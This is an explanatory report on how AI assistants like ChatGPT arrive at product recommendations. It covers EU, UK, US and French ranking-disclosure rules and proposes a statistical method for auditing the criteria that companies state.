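# Auditing the Recommendation Criteria of AI Assistants

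## How an AI assistant arrives at a recommendation

An AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, is a program that answers questions in ordinary language. Both run on large language models, which have learned from huge amounts of text to predict which words come next. People ask assistants which phone to buy, which hotel to book, where to open a bank account and sometimes which party to vote for. The companies publish statements about how their assistants arrive at such recommendations, in some cases because the law requires it. Auditing means checking these statements against what the system does, which requires some idea of where in the system the choice happens.

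About 2% of ChatGPT conversations seek advice on products and services, according to the largest published usage study (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI's economists and the Harvard economist David Deming based the study on 1.5 million conversations, when ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users. Deming told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that a language model sorted the messages into categories, including questions about what to buy, and that the team compared its sorting with that of human readers. OpenAI has also reported 50 million shopping queries a day, according to Briefly's *OpenAI's new ChatGPT shopping tool promises 'in-depth' research*. If the 2% holds for messages too, that implies about 2.5 billion messages a day, or three to four a day per weekly user, so the two numbers are at least compatible. ChatGPT's audience has since grown to 1.2 billion people a week, according to OpenAI's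 *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026).

Surveys produce much bigger percentages because they count people instead of conversations. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations*, cites a July 2026 survey of 2,338 American adults. Of those who use AI at least occasionally, 57.5% said they had at some point bought something on a chatbot's recommendation (and practically the same share had at some point decided against a purchase). Suppose each shopping conversation leads to a purchase with probability *q*, independently of the others. Someone who has had *m* such conversations has then bought at least once with probability

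$$1 - (1 - q)^m.$$

If the chance that a recommendation ends in a sale (*q*) is only 2%, the chance of at least one sale over 42 conversations is 57%. The survey figure therefore doesn't show how often a single recommendation ends in a sale.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a user in Spain types "which espresso machine under 300 euros?" into ChatGPT's consumer interface (the website or app). The model receives this question after a system prompt, a set of instructions from the operator that the user usually cannot see. For ChatGPT, the operator is OpenAI. Software developers can also access the model through the API, where they can fix the model and its settings. A shop that builds its own assistant through the API writes its own system prompt, and could tell the model to mention the house brand first.

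The model may also receive memory, which is information about the user that the assistant keeps from earlier conversations, and custom instructions, which the user writes once in the settings. Two people who type the same words can therefore give the model quite different inputs. OpenAI's help page *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* gives the example of a search for goofy dog costumes. If the user has said they dislike clowns, ChatGPT may leave out clown costumes, and OpenAI concedes that this can be a mistake, since the user might have been open to them. Similarly, an old remark about a tiny kitchen could affect which espresso machines the assistant recommends.

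The next step is retrieval, in which the assistant fetches web pages or product data before it writes. Reviewers, bloggers and shops influence the recommendation at this step because their text goes straight into the model's input. ChatGPT also has a slower mode called shopping research, which opens with a short quiz about preferences such as size, budget and features. OpenAI says this mode relies on public retail sites and avoids "low-quality or spammy sites", and it runs an allowlisting process for merchants who want to be sure they can appear. At launch the tool did not cover Amazon's products, according to Briefly, so it missed a sizeable share of the espresso machines on sale.

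Merchants also send product data directly. OpenAI names Target, Best Buy, The Home Depot and Wayfair among the retailers that have connected to its system. Products from shops on Shopify, a platform for running online stores, are added automatically.

The model uses all of this to select a few machines and write its answer. If the user is on the Free plan or the cheap Go plan, an advertisement may appear below the answer.

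| Step | Who can influence it | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| User message | The user | The user and OpenAI |
| System prompt | The operator | The operator, usually not the user |
| Memory and custom instructions | The user, through earlier conversations and settings | OpenAI, and the user in part |
| Retrieval | Site owners, reviewers, OpenAI | OpenAI; the user gets only the displayed sources, usually a small part of the pages fetched |
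| Merchant product data | Merchants, Shopify, other data providers | OpenAI and the supplier; the user gets what reaches the product card |
| Selection and written answer | OpenAI, through training and policies, and anyone whose text is in the input | The user sees the result, without the alternatives that lost |
| Advertisement | Advertisers, through bids and ad copy, and OpenAI | The user sees the ad; advertisers see totals of views and clicks |

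### How this differs from a ranked list

A price-comparison site works in a way that is easier to inspect. It has a fixed set of candidates, say 140 espresso machines. It computes a score for each one, in the simplest case a weighted sum

$$s_i = w_1 x_{i1} + w_2 x_{i2} + \dots$$

where the *x*'s are attributes of machine *i* such as price and average rating, and the *w*'s are the weights the site gives them. Then it sorts. Real rankings are messier than this, since a trained model often produces the score and the weights can differ from user to user. But a score exists for every candidate, including number 140, and the site can record it. Someone with access to the record can find out why one machine came above another, and can recompute the order with a different price.

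A language model writes its answer one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of a word). If *x* stands for everything in the input, from the system prompt to the fetched pages, the probability of an answer *y* is

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_t P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

The software usually draws each token at random from these probabilities, so the same input can produce different answers. A machine can enter the answer because a fetched review praises it, because a merchant's feed contains it, or because the training text mentioned it often. The formula contains no list of candidates and no score for each machine. The nearest equivalent to a score is the probability that the machine appears in the answer, which an outsider can estimate only by asking many times. The words already generated also affect the recommendation. Once the answer has begun "for beginners, the best choice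 is", the next name depends on "beginners", even if the user never claimed to be one.

Our user's final screen combines the results of different processes. The written recommendation comes from the process just described. The list of merchants that opens when the user selects a machine is, according to OpenAI, a ranking. An auction decides the advertisement, so the paid part of the screen may well have the tidiest records.

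### Three kinds of stated criterion

A stated criterion is a claim about what decides a recommendation, and three parties can make one. OpenAI makes one when it writes that availability and price help determine the order of merchants. The user sets one by typing "under 300 euros". The assistant gives one when it writes that it picked a machine because it is easy to clean.

The company's statement, the user's criterion and the assistant's own reason can fail in different ways. A false company statement misleads everybody who relies on it, and no single conversation will expose it. A machine that costs 340 euros exceeds the user's price limit, which the user can discover by looking up the price. The assistant's own reason can be true of the machine (it is easy to clean) and still have played no part in the choice. Researchers call an explanation faithful when it names the factors that produced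 the answer, and good writing is not evidence that an explanation is faithful.

ChatGPT also labels product images with short criteria of its own, such as "Budget-friendly" or "Most popular". OpenAI warns that the model generates these labels from whatever information it has and that they are not verified. "Budget-friendly" might mean that reviewers often mention good value, even if the product isn't the cheapest, but a shopper could easily take the label for a price comparison.

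### What OpenAI publishes about products and merchants

OpenAI lists three things, besides the user's query and context, that help determine which products ChatGPT shows. The first is structured data, such as prices and descriptions, and other third-party content. The second is "model responses generated by ChatGPT before it considers any new search results". The model's answer from training alone therefore counts too, and a brand that was already famous in the training text may start with an advantage that doesn't appear in any feed or cited page. The third is OpenAI's own safety standards and product policies.

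OpenAI doesn't give weights for the factors on its list. It says only that some will matter more than others depending on the user's needs, and its example is that a $30 budget makes ChatGPT focus more on price. That claim can be tested, but most of the rest of OpenAI's description is consistent with almost any selection of espresso machines.

The price in ChatGPT's first response typically comes from the first merchant on its list, who may not be the cheapest, and merchants' price changes can take time to appear. A machine could be listed at 310 euros while another shop sells it for 285, so whether it meets a limit of 300 depends on which price one uses.

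OpenAI is more definite about merchants, saying that it ranks them by factors including price, quality, stock and whether they are the item's manufacturer or main seller. It expects to personalise this order further. In 2025 the company said the order was "predominantly determined by these providers", meaning the outside firms that supplied the data, and PPC Land noted that price and shipping terms did not set it. The factors for choosing products have changed much less. Search Engine Land's *How ChatGPT search ranks products and merchants*, written the week after the shopping feature came out in spring 2025, already includes the query, saved memories and custom instructions.

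OpenAI more recently changed its statement about partnerships. On 31 October 2026 it still stated on its shopping page that ChatGPT selected product results independently and that no OpenAI partnership influenced them. By 16 November it had replaced this with a shorter assurance that product results are not ads, followed by a pointer to the selection factors. The new wording was still there on 5 December, and OpenAI gives no reason for the change on the page. The change does not establish that partnerships now affect the results, but the assurance no longer covers commercial ties other than advertising. An auditor testing the claim about partnerships therefore has to say which version of the page they are testing.

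### The promise that advertisements do not influence answers

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. Its announcement, *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), states a principle it calls "answer independence": ads do not influence the answers, which OpenAI optimises for "what's most helpful to you". The company repeated the promise on 31 August in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), when its advertising revenue was running at $1 billion a year. OpenAI's current help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, adds that the ads run on systems separate from the chat model, that advertisers cannot "shape, rank, or alter ChatGPT's responses", and that by default ChatGPT cannot see the ads.

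The ad system has its own pipeline, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes. Software turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its content, and uses them to look for matching ads. A language model proposes candidate ads. Filters then check targeting, policy and each campaign's budget, and an auction sets placement and price. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics* calls it a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction" and suggests that advertisers who pay by the click start with a maximum bid of $3 to $5.

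OpenAI gives no formula there, but the textbook version multiplies each bid by a relevance weight. Say a manufacturer bids $4 with a relevance of 0.5, and a coffee shop bids $3 with a relevance of 0.8. Their scores are 2.0 and 2.4, so the shop wins despite the lower bid. It pays the least that would still have won, which is 2.0 / 0.8 = $2.50. (The February announcement mentioned only relevance as the way to choose between several advertisers. The help page now mentions bids too.)

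Information does flow from the conversation to the ad. For users with personalised ads switched on, OpenAI lists the model's responses among the signals it uses to choose ads. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* explains that for users who decline, the current topic still counts, along with general location and device type. Our user in Spain would be in much the same position, since OpenAI did not at first offer personalised ads in the European Economic Area. An ad for a brand that the answer has just recommended is therefore weak evidence against the promise, because an ad system that follows the conversation would produce the same pattern. The one acknowledged path the other way is the "Ask ChatGPT" button on an ad, which shares the ad with the model when a user presses it. Later chats can refer back to that conversation if the user's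 settings allow it.

EconoTimes reports that a delay or failure on the advertising side does not hold up the reply. If so, the reply does not wait for the outcome of the ad auction, which is a good reason to doubt that the winning bid changes the text above the ad. But this account comes from OpenAI, and it covers only how ChatGPT answers, not whether advertising revenue plays any role when the company trains the next model or decides how often to show products. In March 2026 OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" from the ads, but that measures how users feel about ChatGPT, and answers could shift without anybody noticing. Experiments on whether payment changes answers are better evidence.

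The promise is also narrower than it may sound, because it covers only ads and ChatGPT's own answers. Merchant feeds are not ads, and they exist to inform the answers. When OpenAI introduced checkout inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it planned to charge merchants a small fee on each purchase (Fortune, 2025), which would have given it a financial interest in ordinary product results. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Reimagining advertising with AI* that it would test Sponsored Agents, chatbots that represent a business and that users can talk to after clicking an ad. A user who asks a coffee brand's agent about espresso machines is still in a chat window, but answer independence presumably no longer applies.

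Google was also experimenting with chatbot ads, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, though unlike OpenAI it has other businesses to pay for its AI. Advertisers can now bid for ChatGPT ad space through the software of two outside firms, Magnite and PubMatic, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*, which cites three people familiar with the deals.

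### Assistants that buy

Some assistants now make the purchase as well. OpenAI first tried this with a checkout in 2025, which it later moved into apps run by partners, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Retreating From Agentic Commerce*. OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse are newer agents (programs that act on the user's behalf) that can both advise and buy.

Agents that buy on a user's behalf make auditing easier in one way and harder in another. Ordinary chat records rarely show what the user did with the advice. Tannenbaum, whose employer Aiso helps brands become more visible in AI answers, examined 67 recorded shopping exchanges. The assistant offered options or places to buy in 52 of them, and no user later reported a purchase. When an agent makes the purchase, the order shows the product, price and seller. But someone who tells an agent to get a decent espresso machine for under 300 euros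 may never see another machine to compare with the one it chose.

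## What companies must disclose about ranking

Three EU laws require companies to give a general description, the same for everyone, of how their services rank things. The laws do not entitle a shopper to know why ChatGPT named a particular espresso machine. Lawmakers had marketplaces, booking sites and search engines in mind, and each law covers a different set of companies, so much of the difficulty with a chatbot is working out which law applies, if any.

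The laws share a term, main parameters, for the factors that matter most in a ranking.

### The Platform-to-Business Regulation

The earliest of the three ranking duties is in Article 5 of the Platform-to-Business Regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1150* (2019). The regulation protects businesses that depend on platforms to reach customers. Article 5 applies to providers of online intermediation services and online search engines. An online intermediation service, such as a marketplace or an app store, connects businesses with consumers and has a contract with the businesses. An online search engine lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns results in any format.

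A marketplace must set out its main ranking parameters in its terms and conditions, along with the reasons for their relative importance. A search engine usually has no contract with the sites it ranks, so it must publish its main parameters and their relative importance in plain language, on a page anyone can read without logging in, and keep the description up to date. Article 5 has no size threshold, so it binds a small AI search start-up as well as Google. It also applies to providers based outside the EU if the businesses they rank are established or resident in the EU and sell to consumers there, such as a shop in Valencia that appears in ChatGPT's search results.

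If businesses can pay to influence their ranking, directly or indirectly, the company must describe how they can do so and what effect the payment has. One of the regulation's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) gives the example of a business that ranks higher in practice because it accepts extra obligations, such as using the platform's ancillary services. If a merchant rose in ChatGPT's list because it had agreed to use OpenAI's checkout, that agreement could well count as indirect payment, even if no money changed hands.

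Companies don't have to reveal their algorithms, or information that would, with reasonable certainty, let others harm consumers by manipulating the results. But they can never cite commercial interests as a reason to withhold the main parameters. Under Recital 27, the description should at least be based on "actual data on the relevance of the ranking ...". A recital guides how courts read the law and does not impose a duty by itself, but this one is useful to an auditor because it implies that the company has measured something. In its non-binding ranking guidelines of December 2020, the Commission also asks companies to add a "second layer" of explanation to the list of parameters.

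ChatGPT with web search seems to meet the definition of a search engine, and it may also be an intermediation service for merchants that send it product data. The contract with those merchants need not be an express written agreement, and the sale can take place elsewhere. If ChatGPT is both, OpenAI owes one description to the public and another to its merchants.

It is also fairly clear that a written answer can count as a ranking. The regulation defines ranking as relative prominence, or the relevance given to search results, whatever technology is used. An answer that names three espresso machines and calls the first the best for beginners gives that machine prominence, even without a numbered list.

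The main parameters are harder to disclose, because a language model has no weight for price that anyone could look up. OpenAI would have to estimate it, for example by changing a machine's price in the product data, running the same questions again and counting how often the machine still appears. Under Recital 24, providers should also rank "in a non-arbitrary manner". A chatbot usually chooses its words partly at random, but that does not have to make its ranking arbitrary. If a machine appears in 80% of answers at 250 euros and in 30% at 290 euros, price clearly matters. But a merchant who reads only that "price is a factor" will not expect the machine to be missing from one in five answers even at 250 euros.

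A disclosure of this kind, if true, shows how much weight the company gives each attribute, but it cannot show that the resulting ranking is the right one. The OECD (2026) points out that any ranking on several attributes involves a subjective decision about how much each should count.

### Consumer law and hidden payment

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 protects consumers from misleading and aggressive selling. Since May 2022, it has included a ranking rule, Article 7(4a), for traders that let consumers search for products from different sellers. These traders must explain the main parameters that determine the ranking, and their relative importance, in a section that consumers can easily reach from the results page. The directive treats this information as material, so leaving it out is a misleading omission if that is likely to lead the average consumer to a decision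 they would not otherwise have made.

The last sentence of Article 7(4a) exempts providers of online search engines, as the Platform-to-Business Regulation defines them. This made sense in 2019, because that regulation already required search engines to publish a description of how they rank results. But the exemption has an odd effect on chatbots, since it covers an assistant that searches the whole web but not one that searches only a single marketplace's catalogue.

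The directive also blacklists practices that are unfair in all circumstances. Point 11a bans search results that do not clearly disclose paid advertisements or payments made specifically for a higher ranking. It makes no exception for search engines, and an authority does not have to prove that the practice changed anyone's decision. If a manufacturer paid OpenAI to put its espresso machine first in a written answer, and the answer did not disclose the payment, point 11a would very likely apply.

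Other payments are harder to classify. The ban does not cover a flat listing fee unless its purpose is a higher rank. The small fee per purchase that OpenAI planned in 2025 would probably also be lawful without a label if every merchant paid the same, but a merchant that offered a larger fee for a better position would be paying for ranking. A manufacturer can also pay a blogger for a glowing review, which the assistant then fetches and summarises. The blogger must disclose the payment, but OpenAI receives none of the money and point 11a probably does not apply to it. The model can easily omit the blogger's label when it condenses the page into two sentences.

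### The Digital Services Act

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to set out, in their terms and conditions, the main parameters of their recommender systems, which select or order what people see. Platforms must name the most significant criteria, give reasons for their relative importance and describe any options users have to change the parameters.

Under the DSA, an online platform stores information at a user's request and disseminates it to the public, as Instagram and marketplaces with independent sellers do. Ordinary ChatGPT conversations almost certainly don't qualify, because each answer goes to one person. Some of ChatGPT's side features, such as public directories of custom chatbots, might qualify.

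Article 38 requires the largest platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to evaluate things like a person's preferences or interests. For an assistant, the obvious candidate is a mode that ignores memory and earlier conversations. It is less clear whether that mode could use personal information from the current chat. Someone who writes "my kitchen is tiny, which machine?" has given such information, but ignoring it could make the answer useless, and it would be strange to read the law as requiring that.

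Article 38 also has a drafting problem. It applies "in addition to" Article 27, which implies that search engines must already comply with Article 27, but that article mentions only online platforms. The DSA also defines a recommender system as one used by an online platform. Read literally, Article 38 would then have no effect on search engines, and lawmakers can't have intended that, since they named search engines in it. One solution is to broaden the definition for Article 38 alone. Another is to assume that very large search engines must follow both articles. The first stays closer to the text, and under it the DSA does not require ChatGPT to describe its main parameters.

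### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (VLOSE), a category for search services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search feature had 159.1 million, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. OpenAI reported this figure itself, as Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* notes. ChatGPT is the first generative AI service to come under the rules for VLOSEs, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*, so smaller assistants, and those whose makers have not reported enough search users, remain outside them for now.

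The extra duties do not apply yet. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) gives January 2027 as the deadline, while PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) gives the end of December 2026. The DSA allows four months from when the company receives notice. OpenAI will then have to assess and reduce its service's risks to society, such as those to elections or public health, accept independent audits, and give researchers access to data. It will also have to publish a repository of its advertisements, which an auditor could use to find out which coffee brands were advertising in a given month.

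Not everyone will accept that a chatbot is a search engine. The DSA's definition covers searches of websites, but much of what ChatGPT returns is text its own model wrote. The DSA also treats search engines as intermediaries, which typically carry or store other people's information. A sentence such as "this machine suits beginners best" may appear on no website and, unlike a link to a review, is OpenAI's own product.

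The case for classifying ChatGPT as a search engine is stronger, at least for answers that draw on fetched pages. Both the DSA and the 2019 Platform-to-Business Regulation allow results in any format, and Google is still a search engine even though it now writes summaries above its links. Vermeulen and Lemoine, who work at AWO, a Brussels technology policy agency, have argued for this classification since 2023. They point out that users can make ChatGPT their browser's default search engine. They also report that OpenAI has treated ChatGPT in its transparency reports as subject to the DSA's general search-engine duties since 2024. That would make it awkward for OpenAI to deny that ChatGPT is a search engine under the Platform-to-Business Regulation, which defines the term in almost the same words.

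The definition also matters under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which regulates the most powerful companies, known as "gatekeepers". Search Engine Journal reports that a Commission decision of July 2026 opens Google's search data to chatbots that can search the web, provided they count as search engines under the DMA. A chatbot company may therefore have a commercial reason to want its product classified as a search engine.

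### Chat without a web search

ChatGPT does not search the web for every question. If our user in Spain asks which espresso machine to buy, the model may answer from training alone. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and its decision does not appear to separate the functions, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine. They compare the decision to the designation of Snapchat, which was based on the app's social network and not its private messages. It is unclear whether the plain chat will ever get its own designation.

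Whether OpenAI must make ranking disclosures seems to depend on the message. The Platform-to-Business Regulation requires a search engine to explain the relevance it gives to search results, and a reply written without a search has no results to explain. Within one conversation, OpenAI's duty would then apply only to replies for which the software fetched pages, and the user may not notice which ones those are.

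This division looks artificial, because OpenAI says the model's answer from training is a factor even when a search takes place. An honest list of the main parameters for the search would have to include that answer.

In consumer law, Article 7(4a) covers searches for products from different sellers, even when they don't search the web, but it exempts *providers* of search engines. If ChatGPT's search feature makes OpenAI such a provider, the exemption could be read to cover the rest of ChatGPT too, including chat without a search. Then neither law would require OpenAI to describe how those answers rank products. A court could instead limit the exemption to the search feature. That seems the better reading given why lawmakers added the exemption, but the wording doesn't settle the matter.

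Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest that a risk assessment rule in the DSA could also apply. It requires a very large search engine to assess risks from its "related systems", and if the chat function is one, OpenAI would have to examine how the chat selects and presents information. But the assessment deals with harm to society, and a shopper would not learn from it how much price counts in a recommendation.

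### The gap if the regulation goes

| Rule | Who must comply | What they owe, and to whom | ChatGPT with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform-to-Business Regulation, Article 5(1) | Marketplaces and other intermediation services | Main parameters and reasons for their importance, to businesses, in the terms and conditions | Possibly, towards merchants with a contract |
| Platform-to-Business Regulation, Article 5(2) | Search engines of any size | Main parameters and their relative importance, to the public | Yes, on the Commission's view of what a search engine is |
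| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, Article 7(4a) | Traders offering a search across several sellers | Main parameters and their relative importance, to consumers | No, because of the exception for search engines |
| Same directive, blacklist point 11a | Traders that show search results to consumers | A clear label on ads and paid ranking, to consumers | Very likely |
| Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Online platforms | Main parameters and options to change them, to users | Probably not |
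| Digital Services Act, Article 38 | Very large platforms and search engines | An option without profiling, to users | Yes, once the VLOSE duties apply |

Article 5(2) is the only rule in the table that clearly requires OpenAI to tell the public what its search-based recommendations depend on. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to repeal the whole regulation as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes meant to simplify EU digital law. It argued that the DSA and the DMA had largely overtaken the older rules.

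The DMA requires fair and transparent ranking conditions, but only from companies that the Commission has named as gatekeepers. The Commission has not named ChatGPT as one, though Vermeulen and Lemoine think that such a designation "no longer looks far-fetched". The DSA's duty to describe main parameters applies to online platforms, so neither duty covers a search engine that is not a gatekeeper, whether it is ChatGPT or a small start-up.

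The repeal is still a proposal, so the regulation remains in force and the gap is only a possibility. The "finalized" omnibus that Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026) covered in August concerns AI rules. The Commission put the repeal in a separate bill.

If the repeal passes, consumer law would still forbid OpenAI from making misleading statements about its criteria or hiding payment for ranking. But OpenAI could take down its list of factors, or reduce it to a sentence, without clearly breaking a ranking rule, and an auditor would then have no company statement to test. Lawmakers could prevent this with a small amendment, either by deleting the exception for search engines from Article 7(4a) or by adding search engines to Article 27 of the DSA.

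### The Digital Fairness Act proposal

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The Commission writes that the regulation keeps the directive's substance, including the provisions on misleading omissions and the blacklist. Article 7(4a) is one of those provisions and point 11a is on the blacklist, so both ranking rules should survive. If the exception for search engines also survives, the proposal would not close the gap.

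Enforcement would change more. The Commission itself could investigate certain infringements across the EU and impose fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Under the Platform-to-Business Regulation, each member state sets its own penalties. The new rules would apply a year after entering into force, but the European Parliament and the national governments have yet to take positions on them.

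The proposal's other novelty is a set of rules for AI agents that buy things. Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, a Czech overview of the proposal, describes Articles 26 and 27. They concern software that can decide and act with legal effect without human intervention. A law firm that Dolejš cites, Bristows, thinks that this could include simple shopping tools that follow fixed rules. On first use the consumer would have to choose how much freedom the agent gets:

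- it asks before every contract
- it asks only in cases the consumer has specified, for instance above a maximum price
- it never asks

The company would have to confirm the choice in a form the consumer can keep, and the consumer could change it at any time. Before asking for consent, the agent would have to give basic information, including the price and the seller's identity.

These rules would make it easier for users to check whether the agent followed their own criteria. Someone who told the agent to ask before spending more than 300 euros would have a record of that instruction and could compare it with an order for 340 euros. The user would learn much less about why the agent picked this machine from the dozens that cost under 300 euros, because the three settings only determine when the agent may buy. An assistant that only recommends products and leaves the purchase to the user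 does not seem to fall under the definition.

The proposal also includes a duty to inform consumers, meant to keep agents from becoming what the law professor Christoph Busch, in Dolejš's account, calls "double agents", which appear to shop for the user while serving a seller. Busch calls the agent rules the most innovative part of the proposal, although the Commission's impact assessment draws on his own work on the subject. *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), a German collection of expert statements that includes his, welcomes the proposal on condition that authorities enforce it consistently. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) is more reserved and leaves open whether the proposal would protect consumers well when AI agents are involved.

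### Britain, the United States and France

Britain kept Article 5 of the Platform-to-Business Regulation when it left the EU, and Better Regulation's *Article 5 Ranking* shows that it is still in force there. An EU repeal would not affect the British version, so companies could still have to describe how they rank results to British businesses when they no longer have to do so for businesses in the EU.

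The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has also gone beyond disclosure for one company. In October 2025 it gave Google "strategic market status" in general search, which allows the CMA to set rules for how Google behaves. The status covers AI Overviews and AI Mode, the AI-written answers in Google Search, but at the time the CMA left out the Gemini assistant. In January 2026 the CMA proposed a requirement that Google rank fairly and be able to demonstrate this to the CMA. This would let the CMA object to a poor ranking criterion even if Google had described it properly, which is all that the EU's Article 5 requires.

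No general federal law in the United States requires a company to publish the main parameters of its ranking. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies on a broad ban on deceptive practices, and since 2002 it has told search engines that they should clearly distinguish paid results from others. In 2026 it proposed a policy statement on AI answers, but a policy statement explains how an agency interprets existing law, so it could not by itself create a duty to publish ranking factors. OpenAI could therefore keep its criteria private in the United States. But once it promises consumers that ads do not influence answers, the FTC can act if the promise is false and matters to their decisions.

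*Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026), an advisory opinion from France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, found that AI product recommendations were available in France but agents that complete purchases were not yet. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84% of the global market for AI agents in May 2026. The authority also ran an experiment with two agents to see how they handle product conversations and refer to their sources. The disclosure laws do not require anyone to run such tests. They require companies to describe their ranking, and leave it to authorities or outsiders to check whether the description is right.

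### Do companies comply, and do readers benefit?

The Commission concluded in a 2023 review that the Platform-to-Business Regulation had not reached its full potential, partly because many platforms complied poorly and many businesses did not know their rights. The review came before shopping in chatbots was common, so it is stronger evidence about the law's general weakness than about AI assistants.

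OpenAI's shopping page is public, is written in plain language, and names ranking factors, all of which Article 5(2) requires. But it gives little information about the factors' relative importance, offering the example of a $30 budget but no weights. A merchant cannot tell whether a price cut or better reviews would do more for an espresso machine's ranking. This does not seem to provide the "adequate understanding" that Article 5 requires, even allowing for how the factors' importance varies with the question.

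OpenAI's disclosure about payment is also weak, because the company has replaced its assurance about partnerships with a shorter one about ads. The regulation requires a description of indirect payment only if the payment can influence the ranking and is one of the main parameters, so the shorter wording may be lawful. But a reader can no longer tell whether OpenAI has nothing to disclose about partnerships or has not addressed them.

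There is better evidence on how people respond to labels than on how they respond to descriptions of ranking factors. In *Blurred Lines*, a small laboratory study that FTC staff published in 2017, 48 people looked at search pages and articles that contained ads. Participants were more likely to recognise an ad when its label was clearer, although some still missed it. A label appears next to the item it describes, whereas shoppers have to look for a list of main parameters on a help page or in the terms and conditions. Few are likely to do that before buying an espresso machine. Merchants, journalists and auditors are more likely to read the list, and they can use more detail than a shopper would tolerate.

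### A disclosure that someone could check

OpenAI states that ChatGPT ranks merchants by factors including price, quality, stock and whether the merchant is the item's manufacturer or main seller. Almost any order of merchants would fit this description. If the cheapest shop comes last, quality may have outweighed price, and the word "including" leaves room for factors that OpenAI has not named. The example below, which uses invented figures, shows how OpenAI might write the same disclosure so that others could check it.

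> This description applies to merchant lists in ChatGPT's consumer interface in Spain from 1 to 30 November 2026. We list only merchants that report the product as in stock. In lists of exactly five merchants, the merchant with the lowest total price, including delivery, came first in 71% of cases. When the two lowest prices were within 2% of each other, the manufacturer's own shop came first in 64% of the lists that contained it. Memory, fees, commissions and partnerships did not affect the order. We calculated these figures from a random sample of 50,000 lists. We publish earlier versions of this page with their dates.

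The most useful change is the 71% figure. If five merchants were listed in random order, the cheapest would come first 20% of the time, so readers can see that price matters a great deal but doesn't decide everything. If the real figure were 25%, OpenAI could still truthfully call price a factor, but few shoppers would take "factor" to mean such a small effect. Disclosing the percentage also stays within the regulation's limits, because it reveals neither the algorithm nor a way to manipulate it. Merchants learn that low prices help, which OpenAI presumably wants them to believe.

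Outsiders know where to look because the disclosure gives the dates, the country and the interface. If they collect lists in Spain during that month and find the cheapest merchant first in only 40% of them, they can show OpenAI that the results contradict its statement, provided the sample is large enough and covers similar products. No result could contradict the original wording. The statement about stock is stricter, because a single listed merchant that had reported itself out of stock would refute it.

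An outsider can see prices but not contracts, so the sentence about fees and partnerships can be checked only by someone able to compare the lists with OpenAI's commercial records or vary the payment in an experiment. A clear written denial is still useful because the company could be penalized if it turns out to be false.

Ranking is easier to disclose for merchant lists because they have an order. For written recommendations, OpenAI would have to report how often a product appears when people ask the same question many times, and how that share changes with price, reviews or brand. It would also have to choose the questions. "Which espresso machine under 300 euros?" and "a good espresso machine, not too expensive" may produce different shares for the same machine. A company that used only questions with an exact price limit could make price seem to affect its assistant's recommendations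 more than it does for most users.

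## Turning a stated criterion into a testable claim

A stated criterion, such as OpenAI's statement that price affects ChatGPT's recommendations, describes a tendency over many answers. A single recommendation for an expensive espresso machine does not disprove it, because the same question might bring up a cheap machine a minute later. An auditor therefore has to restate the criterion as a claim about probabilities before any set of answers can count against it.

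### A recommendation as a random draw

Let *R* be whatever the auditor records about an answer. It could be the full list of machines, or just a yes or no for whether one brand appears. Then

$$R \sim P(r \mid q, h, s, d, v),$$

which means that *R* is a random draw, and that the probability of each possible result *r* depends on five inputs:

- *q* is the query, which the auditor can word freely.
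- *h* is the user's history, including memory and custom instructions. A fresh logged-out session removes most of it.
- *s* is the system prompt, which an auditor can write only when using the API.
- *d* is the retrieved data, both web pages and product data.
- *v* is the model version with its settings. The logged-out ChatGPT site did not show which model had answered when Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, audited its product advice.

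*P* is the total probability of all the answers that give the same result, however they are worded. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (Sielinski, 2026) similarly treats the sources that assistants cite as draws from a distribution.

An outsider can rarely hold *d* fixed, since the assistant may fetch different pages each time. The consumer interface therefore shows an average over possible retrievals:

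$$P(r \mid q, h, s, v) = \sum_d P(r \mid q, h, s, d, v)\,P(d \mid q, h, s, v).$$

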